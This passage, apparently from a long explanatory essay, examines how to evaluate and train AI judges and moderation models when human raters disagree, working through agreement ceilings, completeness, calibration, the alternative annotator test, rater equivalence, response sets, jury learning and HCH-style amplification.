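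$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$$

A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a moderator 80% of the time. If the majority answer is "remove" for half the posts, kappa is 0.60 between the model and a moderator and 0.36 between two moderators. The model's kappa is the square root of the moderators'.

The model has an advantage because it learned from many moderators, whose individual departures from the majority largely cancelled out. Its disagreements with a moderator therefore come mostly from that one person's departures, while disagreements between two moderators come from both people's. Goldberg's models of clinicians also gained from consistency, but those models could be checked against diagnoses, which confirmed that they had become more accurate.

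The gap widens if the test labels are majority votes. When three such moderators vote on each post, their majority vote matches the population's majority answer 89.6% of the time, so the model scores 89.6%. A fourth moderator would match the vote only 73.8% of the time.

Real ratings behave similarly. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 speech samples from language learners. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.39 on average, but the same raters' individual scores correlated with the average of all 80 at 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the criterion. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), taking a majority vote among either the people or the language models raised the agreement between people and models.

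Moderators also have a different task from the model, since each moderator gives a personal verdict while the model learns to predict the group's. A fairer comparison would ask moderators to predict what most of their colleagues would decide.

### Estimating the human ceiling

Agreement between two people is therefore not the human ceiling, although researchers often use it as one. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out the ceiling for essay marking, where the test label is usually the average of two raters' scores. Uto writes rater j's score for essay i as

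$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

T_i is the average score that the whole pool of raters would give the essay, and ε_ij is one rater's departure from it. Let ρ₁ be the share of the variation in single scores that comes from differences in T. If the departures are independent, averaging k raters' scores raises this share to

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

Two raters' scores then correlate at ρ₁, another rater's scores correlate with the average at √(ρ₁ρ_k), and the scores of a model that always outputs T correlate with the average at √ρ_k, which is the ceiling. Uto estimated all three for two collections of essays, using a version of kappa that penalises large score differences more than small ones.

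| | Essays by English learners | Essays on eight set topics |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 0.501 | 0.754 |
| Another rater with the average | 0.577 | 0.805 |
| Ideal model with the average | 0.816 | 0.926 |
| Standard model with the average | 0.538 | 0.752 |
| Stronger published model | 0.685 | 0.817 |

On the learners' essays, the standard model beats the agreement between two raters but would do slightly worse than another rater. The stronger model does better than another rater would and is still well short of the ceiling. (Its developers tested it on somewhat different data, so the comparison is approximate.)

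The highest correlation a model could reach with people's ratings depends on how many ratings each item has. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates this ceiling for ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph. It is 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The study's model reached 0.26 where the ceiling was 0.74, so noisy ratings explain only part of its low score.

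A removal rate of 60% can come from settled differences between moderators or from each moderator's own inconsistency, and Uto's ε includes both. Separating the two requires asking the same moderators again. The ceiling on a model's agreement depends on the cause, because a model that knows who is on duty can match consistent moderators 100% of the time, but inconsistent ones only 60% of the time. Hoffman used repeated ratings to set a ceiling for a model of one judge.

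*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a related method, disagreement deconvolution, which estimates each rater's stable opinion and treats it as the right answer for that rater. This removes raters' slips, but it sharply lowers the reported performance of some models because a single output can't match opposing opinions.

Uto warns that the estimates can be wrong if raters share biases. Averaging does not cancel a bias that everybody has. If all the moderators miss sarcasm, their agreement and the estimated ceiling will both be high, and a model that also misses sarcasm can reach that ceiling.

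### Completeness

A score is easier to interpret when we know both the ceiling and how well a trivial method would do. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, combine the two in a measure they call completeness, the share of the attainable improvement over a naive baseline that a model achieves:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

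Each E is an expected error on new data. Suppose a baseline that always answers "keep" disagrees with a random moderator 40% of the time, a model disagrees 25% of the time, and the best possible predictor disagrees 20% of the time. The model's completeness is then (40 − 25)/(40 − 20), or 75%.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best possible error with a lookup table that predicts the average or most common past answer for each item. One of their examples uses data from 179 students, who stated the lowest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes.

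| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery's average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory accounts for people distorting probabilities and treating gains and losses differently, but its predictions still have a large error. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the students gave different answers to the same lottery and no model given only the lottery could predict them all. The best model of how people make up "random" sequences of coin flips was only 24% complete, so there is much more to discover about how people do this.

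Completeness depends on the information the model receives. If the lottery data identified each student, the best possible error would fall and prospect theory would be less complete, even though its predictions would not change. The lookup table also needs many answers to every item, which is practical for 50 lotteries but not for a stream of posts that each appear once, unless the platform pays for many ratings of a sample.

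High completeness is weak evidence about how people decide, because the lookup table scores 100% by definition and contains no theory. Fudenberg and colleagues note that prospect theory might score well because it is flexible enough to imitate such a table on many datasets. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several later studies in which economic models were nearly complete, and recommends also measuring how restrictive a model is.

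### Five readings of one comment

For the *GoEmotions* dataset, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Three people read each comment, and two more joined if no two of the three agreed on any emotion. The researchers then discarded every label that only one person had chosen. At least two people agreed on some label for 94% of the comments, but three or more did so for only 31%.

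The comment in Section 1 that two of five readers labeled "approval" comes from this collection. Kucharski quotes it as "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One reader chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, another admiration, another gratitude, and the last approval and desire. If we score against the consensus, a model that outputs only "approval" gets a perfect score, while the three readers who did not choose "approval" get nothing right and the other two each have one correct label and one false alarm.

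Kucharski measured how well each annotator matched the consensus across the dataset, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and false alarms. The model that Demszky and colleagues trained on the consensus labels scored 0.46, better than 87% of the annotators. Kucharski concludes that at best the model is learning the researchers' aggregation rule, not a general theory of human emotion.

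That conclusion is right about the comparison with annotators, but the model may also have learned something more general. Demszky and colleagues took models trained on GoEmotions and trained them further on other emotion datasets. With only 100 or 200 examples from the new dataset, these models did better than models not trained on GoEmotions. The advantage disappeared when there were plenty of new examples.

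Annotators had to identify which emotions the writer had expressed, but nobody asked the writer, who might have been able to correct all five annotators. The annotators saw no surrounding conversation, and all 82 of them were native English speakers from India, who might share a reading of an unfamiliar forum that differs from its users'. Predicting the consensus better than 87% of them does not show that the model understood the writer better than they did.

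### When experts barely agree

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether AI-generated research questions in astronomy anticipated later work. Raters read later abstracts and decided whether each question had been answered, partly addressed, posed by others but left open, or not addressed. On 90 questions, a non-expert and a professional annotation team agreed with a kappa of only 0.17. Five judge models agreed with the professional team at kappas of 0.17 to 0.26, about as well as the non-expert did or better.

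This is a very low bar. By the square-root rule above, a model that captured a view shared by both humans could reach a kappa of roughly 0.41. The judge models' agreement with the non-expert was close to zero, but two of the most recent models, from different companies, agreed with each other at 0.60. A developer who checked the judges only against each other would have thought them far more reliable. Mao concludes that the categories are underdetermined, meaning that careful readers can apply the same definitions and choose different labels. That is plausible, but the study had only one pair of human raters, and the non-expert used "not addressed" for 9 questions while the professional team used it for 24. Two professional teams might have agreed much better.

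The main judge model responded to the evidence even though its agreement with people was low. When Mao paired each question with abstracts retrieved for a different question, the share of questions that the judge rated as at least partly addressed or posed fell from 74% to 20%. Mao could be fairly sure what the answer should be for these mismatched pairs, even though nobody could reliably label the original ones.

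The company Redpine found a similar pattern with more experts. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, asked three biomedical experts whether AI-written answers stated, contradicted or did not address particular claims. Two judge models agreed with individual experts at average kappas of 0.59 and 0.55, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.48. The square-root rule would allow an ideal judge to reach about 0.69, so averaging alone could explain why the judges came out ahead. (With three labels and unequal frequencies, the rule is only a rough guide.)

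Dorm and Vesterbacka describe their result as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". Before collecting the labels, they decided to call a judge adequate only if the experts' agreement with each other (alpha) reached 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 on the three-way label. The experts reached 0.53 and 0.49, so the study does not establish whether the judge is adequate. Fixing the thresholds in advance was sensible, because researchers may be tempted to present a judge that beats the experts as a success.

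Disagreement among people can also hide a model's weakness. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a biased coin in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. If 90% of radiologists would give the majority answer about a scan, another radiologist should match that answer 90% of the time, and a random guesser 50%. If only 60% would give it, the radiologist should match it 60% of the time and is barely distinguishable from the guesser.

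The test used 500 chest X-rays. Three other radiologists and several AI models were judged against the majority answer of five radiologists. One task was to detect support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Agreement among the five radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of the other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| Four to one | 105 | 90% | 77% |
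| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% |

Gemini 3 looks nearly as good as the radiologists on disputed scans but far worse on unanimous ones. For enlarged hearts, its overall F1 score was 0.66, compared with 0.68 for the radiologists, but on unanimous scans it was 0.35, compared with 0.70. The gap on unanimous scans is less certain than it looks, because only about six of those 162 scans showed an enlarged heart.

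Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. They also suggest that where 60% of experts agree, any classifier's expected accuracy is 60%. That is true of a classifier that answers like another randomly chosen expert. But a model that always gave the answer favoured by 60% of radiologists would match the majority vote of five randomly chosen radiologists about 68% of the time, because a majority vote averages out some of the individual disagreement.

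### When consensus is the right standard

Consensus is still useful when a question has a correct answer and people's errors tend to cancel out. In 1907, Francis Galton reported on a competition in which hundreds of people had guessed the weight of an ox. As Kucharski recounts, their average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The high guesses had offset the low ones. Similarly, if five doctors are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 94% of the time. A model that agrees with this majority more often than any one doctor does is probably better at diagnosis than each of them.

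Under these conditions, agreement can even reveal accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) sets out to compare a model with the average human against a true label that nobody has observed, and distinguishes this from agreement with combined human labels. The earlier example shows how such an inference can work. Suppose every post has a correct answer, raters do better than chance, and everyone's errors are independent. If two raters agree 68% of the time, each must be right 80% of the time. Let a be the model's accuracy. It agrees with a rater when both are right or both are wrong, so an observed agreement of 80% gives

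$$0.8a + 0.2(1 - a) = 0.8, \quad\text{and hence}\quad a = 1$$

If the posts have no correct answers, the two percentages show only that the model always sides with the majority, not that it is always right.

As with Dawid and Skene's method, agreement data alone may not show when the assumptions fail. If no moderator recognises a new slang insult, they will all keep it, and the calculation will count their agreement as perfect accuracy.

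People can also create a standard by agreeing on criteria first. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this for AI-written news answers. Senior experts explain their reasoning, staff turn it into written standards, and other experts apply them. Agreement between two experts reached alphas of 0.69 to 0.83 this way, and an automated judge matched the expert consensus with F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.97. We can reasonably call an expert's label a mistake when the standards clearly require a different one. But sharing standards also makes the experts' errors less independent, so their agreement is no evidence that the standards are good. Goldfarb and colleagues recognise that some disagreements are "reasonable pluralism". They refer these to a larger group and, if necessary, settle them by majority vote, in which case the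 judge's score measures how well it predicts the vote.

Sometimes people want to predict the vote itself. Kucharski gives the example of LIBOR, an interest rate calculated by averaging estimates that banks submitted. Traders put a lot of effort into forecasting it, and a forecast was right if it matched the published average, regardless of what anyone thought of the banks' estimates. Similarly, if a platform wants to know how its appeals panel will vote, a prediction is right if it matches the panel's vote.

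## What can replace a single answer key in evaluation?

A platform choosing between two moderation models needs some way to compare them, even if nobody can say which posts are insulting enough to remove. Different standards can favour different models. The platform could prefer the model that best predicts how moderators split, the one that could best stand in for a moderator, the one that best identifies which answers moderators consider reasonable, or the one that leads to the same removals as the moderators' decisions.

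### Matching the proportions

The most direct replacement for an answer key is the target distribution. If six in ten moderators would remove "Whatever you say, boss", a model should give removal a probability of 0.6. Log loss can score such predictions as well as train them. A simpler score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probability q and a single vote y, which is 1 for "remove" and 0 for "keep". If a proportion p of moderators would remove the post, the expected score is

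$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second part comes from the moderators' disagreement, and no model can reduce it. It is 0.24 for this post, so a model that predicts 0.6 scores 0.24 and one that predicts 0.9 scores 0.33.

One vote per post is enough to compare two models if there are many posts, because disagreement among moderators adds the same amount to both models' average scores. Measuring how far a model is from perfect requires two votes per post. Two randomly chosen moderators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half their rate of disagreement gives the average amount added to the score. For example, if pairs of moderators disagree on 30% of posts and a model's Brier score is 0.19, disagreement accounts for 0.15 and the model's error for 0.04, which corresponds to missing the true proportion by about 20 percentage points.

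Finding out which posts the model is wrong about takes many more votes. Even with ten votes on a post, an observed proportion of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15. The raters also need to vary. If the same five moderators vote on everything, one strict moderator shifts every proportion in the same direction, and adding posts won't average that out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many raters per item are needed to compare two models reliably. When the analysis accounted for each rater's behavior across items, the best number rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset. These figures are for average absolute error, where the one-vote shortcut does not work.

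*Judging with Confidence* applies the distribution standard to judge models that compare two replies. The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, to state the probability that the second reply is better, using the Brier score on one vote for each of 50,000 pairs. They tested it on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. Its average squared distance from the observed proportions was 0.076, compared with 0.126 when the original model stated its confidence. Rescaling the original model's internal probabilities with a single adjustable number brought the distance down to 0.084. Retraining had a larger advantage over rescaling with a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, reaching 0.089 against 0.117. Sampling error from ten votes adds at most 0.025 to any of these figures, so even the best model typically missed the true proportion by more than 20 percentage points.

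The votes in this experiment came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, which answered as randomly chosen personas. The results show that a model can move closer to a given distribution, but they are weak evidence of how closely it would match the proportions of votes in a group of real people.

Developers often also report calibration. A model is calibrated if moderators remove 70% of the posts to which it gives a probability of 0.7, and so on for every other probability. This is a much easier test. If moderators remove 12% of all posts, a model that always answers 0.12 is perfectly calibrated even though it can't tell one post from another. In the experiment with Gemma, the rescaled version was slightly better calibrated than the retrained one, but the rescaled version's predictions were further from the proportions.

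### Divided people and uncertain models

A prediction of 50% can mean two things. The model may have good reason to think that moderators are evenly split, or it may think they all agree and not know which way. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two with a standard formula:

$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big] + I(y;\,p)$$

Here H is entropy, m is the current estimate of the proportions, p is the true proportions and y is one further vote. The first term on the right is the disagreement we expect among the raters, and more votes won't reduce it. The second term is how much we would learn about p from another vote, and it shrinks as votes come in.

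Lail tested a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Lail compared two sets of label proportions by summing their absolute differences, which gives a value from 0 to 2. When Lail split each pair's 100 labels into two halves, the halves differed by 0.158 on average. The model's predictions were off by about three times that, while its stated confidence averaged over 90 out of 100. This comparison may be too lenient on the model, because both halves contain sampling error. A perfect prediction contains none, so it should differ from a half by only about 0.11.

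The model's stated confidence was no better in a second experiment, where it predicted the rolls of loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its confidence was about 91% when the description contained no information about the die, but averaged 15% with the most informative descriptions, even though those predictions were almost exactly right.

Lail suggests collecting expert labels for items where the judge lacks information, rather than items where experts disagree. Labelling the top tenth of items ranked this way removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when items were ranked by total uncertainty. However, labelling the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so a platform could get nearly all of the benefit without the ranking formula.

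Image classifiers don't reliably signal human disagreement either. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight of them with human votes, using about 50 votes on each of 10,000 small photographs and up to ten on each of 3,572 pictures of facial expressions. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the spread of human votes ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces, people were divided but all eight models gave the same answer.

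The first percentage sounds worse than it is, because Singh and Pakrashi count people as divided if even one dissents. If each of 50 people independently pressed the wrong button 1% of the time, about 40% of the photographs would have a dissenter. The models had also learned from a single label per image, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that training on majority labels gives worse predictions of how people vote.

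Stray button presses are also a problem for the distribution standard, because a model has to predict them to match the votes perfectly.

### Standing in for a rater

A platform may care less about proportions than about whether it can stop paying for some of its moderators' judgements. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this. It compares the model with each rater in turn and uses the remaining raters as the reference. For rater j and a given item, the tester works out what share of the other raters gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as j. Let ρ_j^f be the proportion of items on which the model does at least as well as j, and ρ_j^h the proportion on which j does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats rater j if the data show, at the usual level of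 statistical significance, that

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. A model passes if it beats at least half the raters, after a correction for running several tests at once.

Suppose the model and moderator A disagree on 20 of 100 posts. Most of the other moderators side with the model on 8 of these and with A on 12. The two tie on the remaining 80, so ρ^f is 0.88 and ρ^h is 0.92. The model's shortfall of 0.04 is within the allowance, ε, of 0.1. But a t-test on 100 posts gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the true shortfall could still be 0.1 or more. The same proportions on 200 posts would give a p-value of about 0.03, and the model would beat A if no correction were needed.

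Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. They tried six language models and four prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. This is a generous way to count successes, because up to 24 combinations were tried on each dataset.

The test needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet this requirement. Their version, on which Calderon also worked, draws a few human answers for each item at random and replaces one of them with the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the all-human panel, and repeats this on many random resamples of the items. At the default settings, the model passes if the resamples show that alpha falls by less than

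$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

Of 201 model-dataset combinations, 71 (35%) passed. With each model's best prompt, 95 (47%) passed. Success depended mostly on the dataset.

This margin is widest where people agree least. If human alpha is 0.8, the model may lower it by 0.02, or 2.5%. If human alpha is 0.2, the model may lower it by 0.08, or 40%. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The two human raters of astronomy questions in Mao's study reached only 0.17. For the next version, Mao plans to use fewer labels, define them by conditions that raters can check, and measure human agreement before scoring any judge against it.

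A model can also pass while disagreeing with a small group of raters. If only a tenth of the moderators recognise a slur, the model's answer will usually replace that of a moderator who missed it, so a model that also misses it can still pass. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group, but the platform has to know which groups matter and who belongs to them.

### How many raters is a model worth?

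A model that passes either test is roughly as useful as one typical rater. That may not be enough for a platform that sends each post to five moderators and wants to replace all five. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, measure a model by its rater equivalence, which an earlier version of the work called survey equivalence. This is the smallest number of raters whose combined judgement scores as well as the model:

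$$k^* = \min\{k : S(k) \ge S(\text{model})\}$$

Resnick and colleagues argue for scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the results, rather than scoring it against the majority vote. The choice can reverse how two models rank. Suppose five moderators vote on each post. Model X goes against the majority on two posts where the moderators split three to two, and model Y goes against all five moderators on one post. Y ranks higher under majority-vote scoring because it makes one mistake and X makes two. X ranks higher when the scores are averaged over individual moderators. It matches two moderators instead of three on each of its two posts, which loses it 0.4 points in total, while Y matches none instead of five on its post and loses a full point.

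For example, the moderators in the previous section each gave the majority answer with probability 0.8. For them, S(k) is how often the majority vote of k moderators matches another moderator's answer.

| Moderators voting | Agreement with another moderator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% |
| 3 | 73.8% |
| 5 | 76.5% |
| 7 | 78.0% |
| Very many | 80.0% |

A model that agrees with a moderator 75% of the time does better than the majority vote of three moderators and worse than the majority vote of five. A fourth moderator doesn't improve the vote if a coin toss settles ties, so the model's rater equivalence is five.

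This number is easy to explain to a manager, but it depends on the raters as much as on the model. If each moderator gave the majority answer only 60% of the time, a model that matched a moderator's answer 56% of the time would do as well as the majority vote of 17 moderators. The platform might learn more by asking why its moderators are so inconsistent.

In Lail's experiment, the method combined the judge's predictions with human labels for the same sentences and gave each prediction about as much weight as five labels. This five is not comparable to the five in the table, because it applies to estimating the proportions, while the table's applies to matching another rater's answer.

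### Which answers people find reasonable

The standards described so far use one answer from each rater. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must pick one, and people and models may have different habits when they pick. Guerdan and colleagues argue that a judge model should instead match people's response sets, meaning all the answers they consider reasonable.

A simplified version of their model shows how the forced answer arises. Suppose the question is whether a post is insulting, and let f be the probability that someone who accepts both answers says "yes". Then

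$$P(\text{says yes}) = P(\text{accepts only yes}) + f \times P(\text{accepts both})$$

Suppose 40% of people accept only "no" and 60% accept both "yes" and "no". People who accept both say "yes" 10% of the time, perhaps because they are reluctant to accuse anyone. Judge model A matches these proportions exactly but outputs "yes" 90% of the time when it accepts both. Judge model B nearly always accepts only "no".

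| | Accepts only "yes" | Accepts only "no" | Accepts both | Says "yes" when forced | Finds "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 40% | 60% | 6% | 60% |
| Judge A | 0% | 40% | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| Judge B | 6% | 94% | 0% | 6% | 6% |

Judge B matches the people's forced answers perfectly, and judge A matches them very poorly. Collecting more forced answers would only make the platform more confident in this result. But if the platform's policy is to remove a post when at least half of its moderators would find "insulting" a reasonable description, the people and judge A would remove this post, while judge B would keep it.

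Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers determine the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that the instructions cover every case where more than one answer seems reasonable. Adding a third option, "both", to a yes-or-no question fully specifies the task if raters must choose it whenever "yes" and "no" both seem reasonable. Without such an option, infinitely many combinations of response sets fit the same forced answers, as the people and judge B illustrate.

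Guerdan and colleagues used nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They measured how well a judge served a later purpose, such as filtering content. When they chose a judge by the usual method, agreement with forced human answers, it performed up to 31% worse than the judge they chose using response sets.

The judges answered in both formats, but the existing human data contained only forced answers. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to simulate the people's response sets. They assumed that someone who said "no" would also have accepted "yes" with some probability β, which gives

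$$P(\text{finds yes reasonable}) = P(\text{says yes}) + \beta \times P(\text{says no})$$

For the people in the table, β is 54/94, or 57%. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values based on their measurements of the language models. The 31% is the worst result under assumptions about people that nobody had checked by asking them. This result is good evidence that forced answers can lead a developer to choose a bad judge, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Each simulation also used the same β for every item in a task, whereas real moderators may find it easier to say "yes" about some posts than others.

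A developer who already has forced answers doesn't have to start again. Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items was enough to estimate β and recover most of the benefit. They also found that comparing proportions was less misleading than using measures of exact agreement such as kappa, so it is the better option when a developer can't collect more answers.

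Response sets also have problems. Choosing every reasonable answer may take longer than choosing one, particularly from a long list. A moderator might tick "both" because each answer is defensible, because they don't understand the post, or because it's the quickest way to finish. The question may also prompt a view the moderator didn't have before.

### The decision that follows

Sometimes the platform knows exactly what it will do with the scores, and can test that directly. Suppose it removes a post when the share of people who find "insulting" reasonable is at least τ. Write r_people and r_model for the shares according to the people and the model. Guerdan and colleagues measure decision consistency as the proportion of posts on which the two lead to the same action:

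$$C = P\big(\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{model}} \ge \tau] = \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{people}} \ge \tau]\big)$$

A model can be closer to the true share than another model and still make the wrong decision. If 60% of people find the label "insulting" reasonable and the removal threshold τ is 50%, a model that estimates 45% wrongly keeps the post, even though its error is half that of a model that estimates 90% and removes it.

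A researcher who wants to know how common insults are needs a different measure. Errors on individual posts don't matter for this purpose if they cancel out, so Guerdan and colleagues look at the bias in the total:

$$B = P(r_{\text{model}} \ge \tau) - P(r_{\text{people}} \ge \tau)$$

Suppose people's answers would lead to the removal of 20 posts out of 100. One model also removes 20 posts, but only 10 of them are the same. Its total has no bias, but it makes the wrong decision on 20 posts. Another model removes 15 of the right posts and no others. It makes only 5 wrong decisions, but it underestimates the number of insults by a quarter. The first model is better for the researcher, who needs an accurate count, and the second is better for the users.

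This approach lets the platform choose τ openly. A site for children might remove any post that a fifth of people could reasonably call insulting, while a political forum might remove a post only if four-fifths could. When raters are forced to choose one answer, this decision depends partly on their private habits for breaking ties.

The disadvantage is that the result holds only for that threshold. Two models that agree with people about which posts pass 50% may differ widely about which pass 80%, so a change of policy requires a new test. Companies that supply judge models often don't know how their customers will use them. In that case, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the shares directly, using the average squared difference between the model's shares and the people's.

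### What passing each test shows

A model that always outputs the majority's answer would probably pass the alternative annotator test easily, because its answers would rarely differ from the group's. But it would do badly at matching proportions, since it would treat a six-to-four split as unanimous. Whether that matters depends on what the platform's operators want to know.

| Standard | What the tester must collect | What a good result shows | What it can hide |
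|---|---|---|---|
| Matching proportions | Votes from many different raters | The model predicts how this group divides on this question | Voters who would also have accepted another answer |
| Alternative annotator test | At least three raters' answers to 50–100 items | The model fits the group about as well as a typical member | Disagreement with a small group |
| Rater equivalence | Several raters' answers to each item | The model does as well as a certain number of raters together | Raters so inconsistent that they are easy to match |
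| Response sets | Every answer that each rater finds reasonable | The model and the raters accept the same answers | Differences in which answer they would choose if they had to |
| Same decisions | Any of the above, and a threshold | The same posts come down, or the totals match | Errors that would matter at another threshold |

These results don't show that the human answers were good. If every moderator misses a new slang insult, a model that recognises it will do worse by every standard in the table than one that also misses it.

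## What should a system be trained towards when no target is fixed?

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to training a model on whatever answers its moderators give. Some still use particular people's answers as the target, while others treat those answers only as evidence of something else.

### Choosing a jury

One proposal is to decide openly whose judgement the model should follow. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets a developer make this choice even after collecting the labels. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The 17,280 raters also gave details such as their gender, race and political affiliation. They trained a model to predict how each rater would score a comment, much as a film service predicts what each subscriber will like. An ordinary classifier would learn one score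 per comment.

The developer then fills twelve seats, for example with six women and six men. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts each one's score and averages the twelve. It repeats this with many draws and returns the median of those averages.

Suppose raters from one group would give the comment "Whatever you say, boss" an average score of 0.6, raters from another group would give it 2, and the platform removes comments that score at least 1. A jury of twelve with three members from the second group averages 0.95 and keeps the comment, while a jury with four averages 1.07 and removes it. The system can search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that reverses a verdict, so the developer can see how much the verdict depends on the choice of jury.

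The jury model's predictions for individual raters were wrong by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities was wrong by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals, and a person's group was a fairly poor guide to their ratings. The standard classifier also fitted some groups much worse than others, with an error of 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. The jury model's errors for those groups were 0.62 and 0.65.

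Gordon and colleagues asked 18 people who moderate communities on sites such as Discord and Reddit to choose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White raters and 31.5 times its share of non-binary raters. Their predicted verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones that divided raters more than usual. The comparison changed both the model and the juries, so some of these differences may come from the new model.

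The best argument for this approach is that every classifier reflects somebody's judgement, and users can only dispute the choice if they can see it. The platform can also vary the jury with the subject, for instance by giving women more seats for comments about women. But someone still has to pick the jurors, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They also acknowledge that a platform could use its jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

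The simulated jurors also never talk to each other, so averaging their twelve predicted first reactions leaves out any effect of discussion. On a panel of real moderators, somebody might point out that the person who wrote "Whatever you say, boss" had thanked the stranger two messages earlier, and others might change their minds.

### A person with unlimited help

If people would change their minds after more thought, perhaps the model should be trained towards what they would say then. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an idealised judge called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is a person who answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. A moderator could ask one copy what the earlier messages suggest about the two users, and another how strangers usually take the word "boss". Those copies could break their questions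 into smaller ones and pass those on to their own copies.

Nobody could assemble this many people, but developers can try to approximate the result. They train a model M to imitate a person who has M's help, a combination written Amp(M). Then they give the person the improved model and train again. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, a 2020 survey, explains that the process tends towards a model that further rounds would not change:

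$$M^* = \mathrm{Amp}(M^*)$$

This fixed point is HCH.

The definition is circular, so it may not give a definite answer. It gives one if every question leads only to strictly simpler ones and the person always responds the same way to the same help. The chain then ends in questions the person can answer unaided. Those answers determine the answers one level up, and so on to the top.

But the moderator might just ask a copy "Should this post come down?" and repeat the reply. Then "remove" and "keep" both fit the definition, because the moderator says whatever the copy says. If the moderator always contradicted the copy, neither answer would fit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that people may not always manage to break questions into strictly simpler ones. There may then be several fixed points, and which one training reaches seems to depend on how early versions of the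 model made their predictions.

HCH is attractive because, in the ideal case, people do all the thinking and developers can control what those people are told to do. There is also some evidence that the training can work. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), training was stable without an external measure of success, and a second model learned to play the human's part, which saved human effort. Those experiments used algorithmic tasks with known right answers, so they do not show that the method would give good answers to contested questions.

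HCH may give different answers for different people, even if it gives one definite answer for each person. A strict moderator and a lenient one could each consult a million copies of themselves and still disagree about "boss". Copies of one person also share that person's blind spots. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objects that if we noticed a systematic flaw in how HCH reasons, we would have no systematic way to correct it.

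### Learning norms from imperfect feedback

Demski's own proposal starts from how people learn a language. Nearly all children learn to speak correctly, even though the adults they learn from make mistakes and nobody can write down all the rules of English. Correct English is not simply whatever people say, since speakers recognise some of their own sentences as mistakes. Demski calls this kind of learning "learning normativity" and would like machines to learn other standards in the same way.

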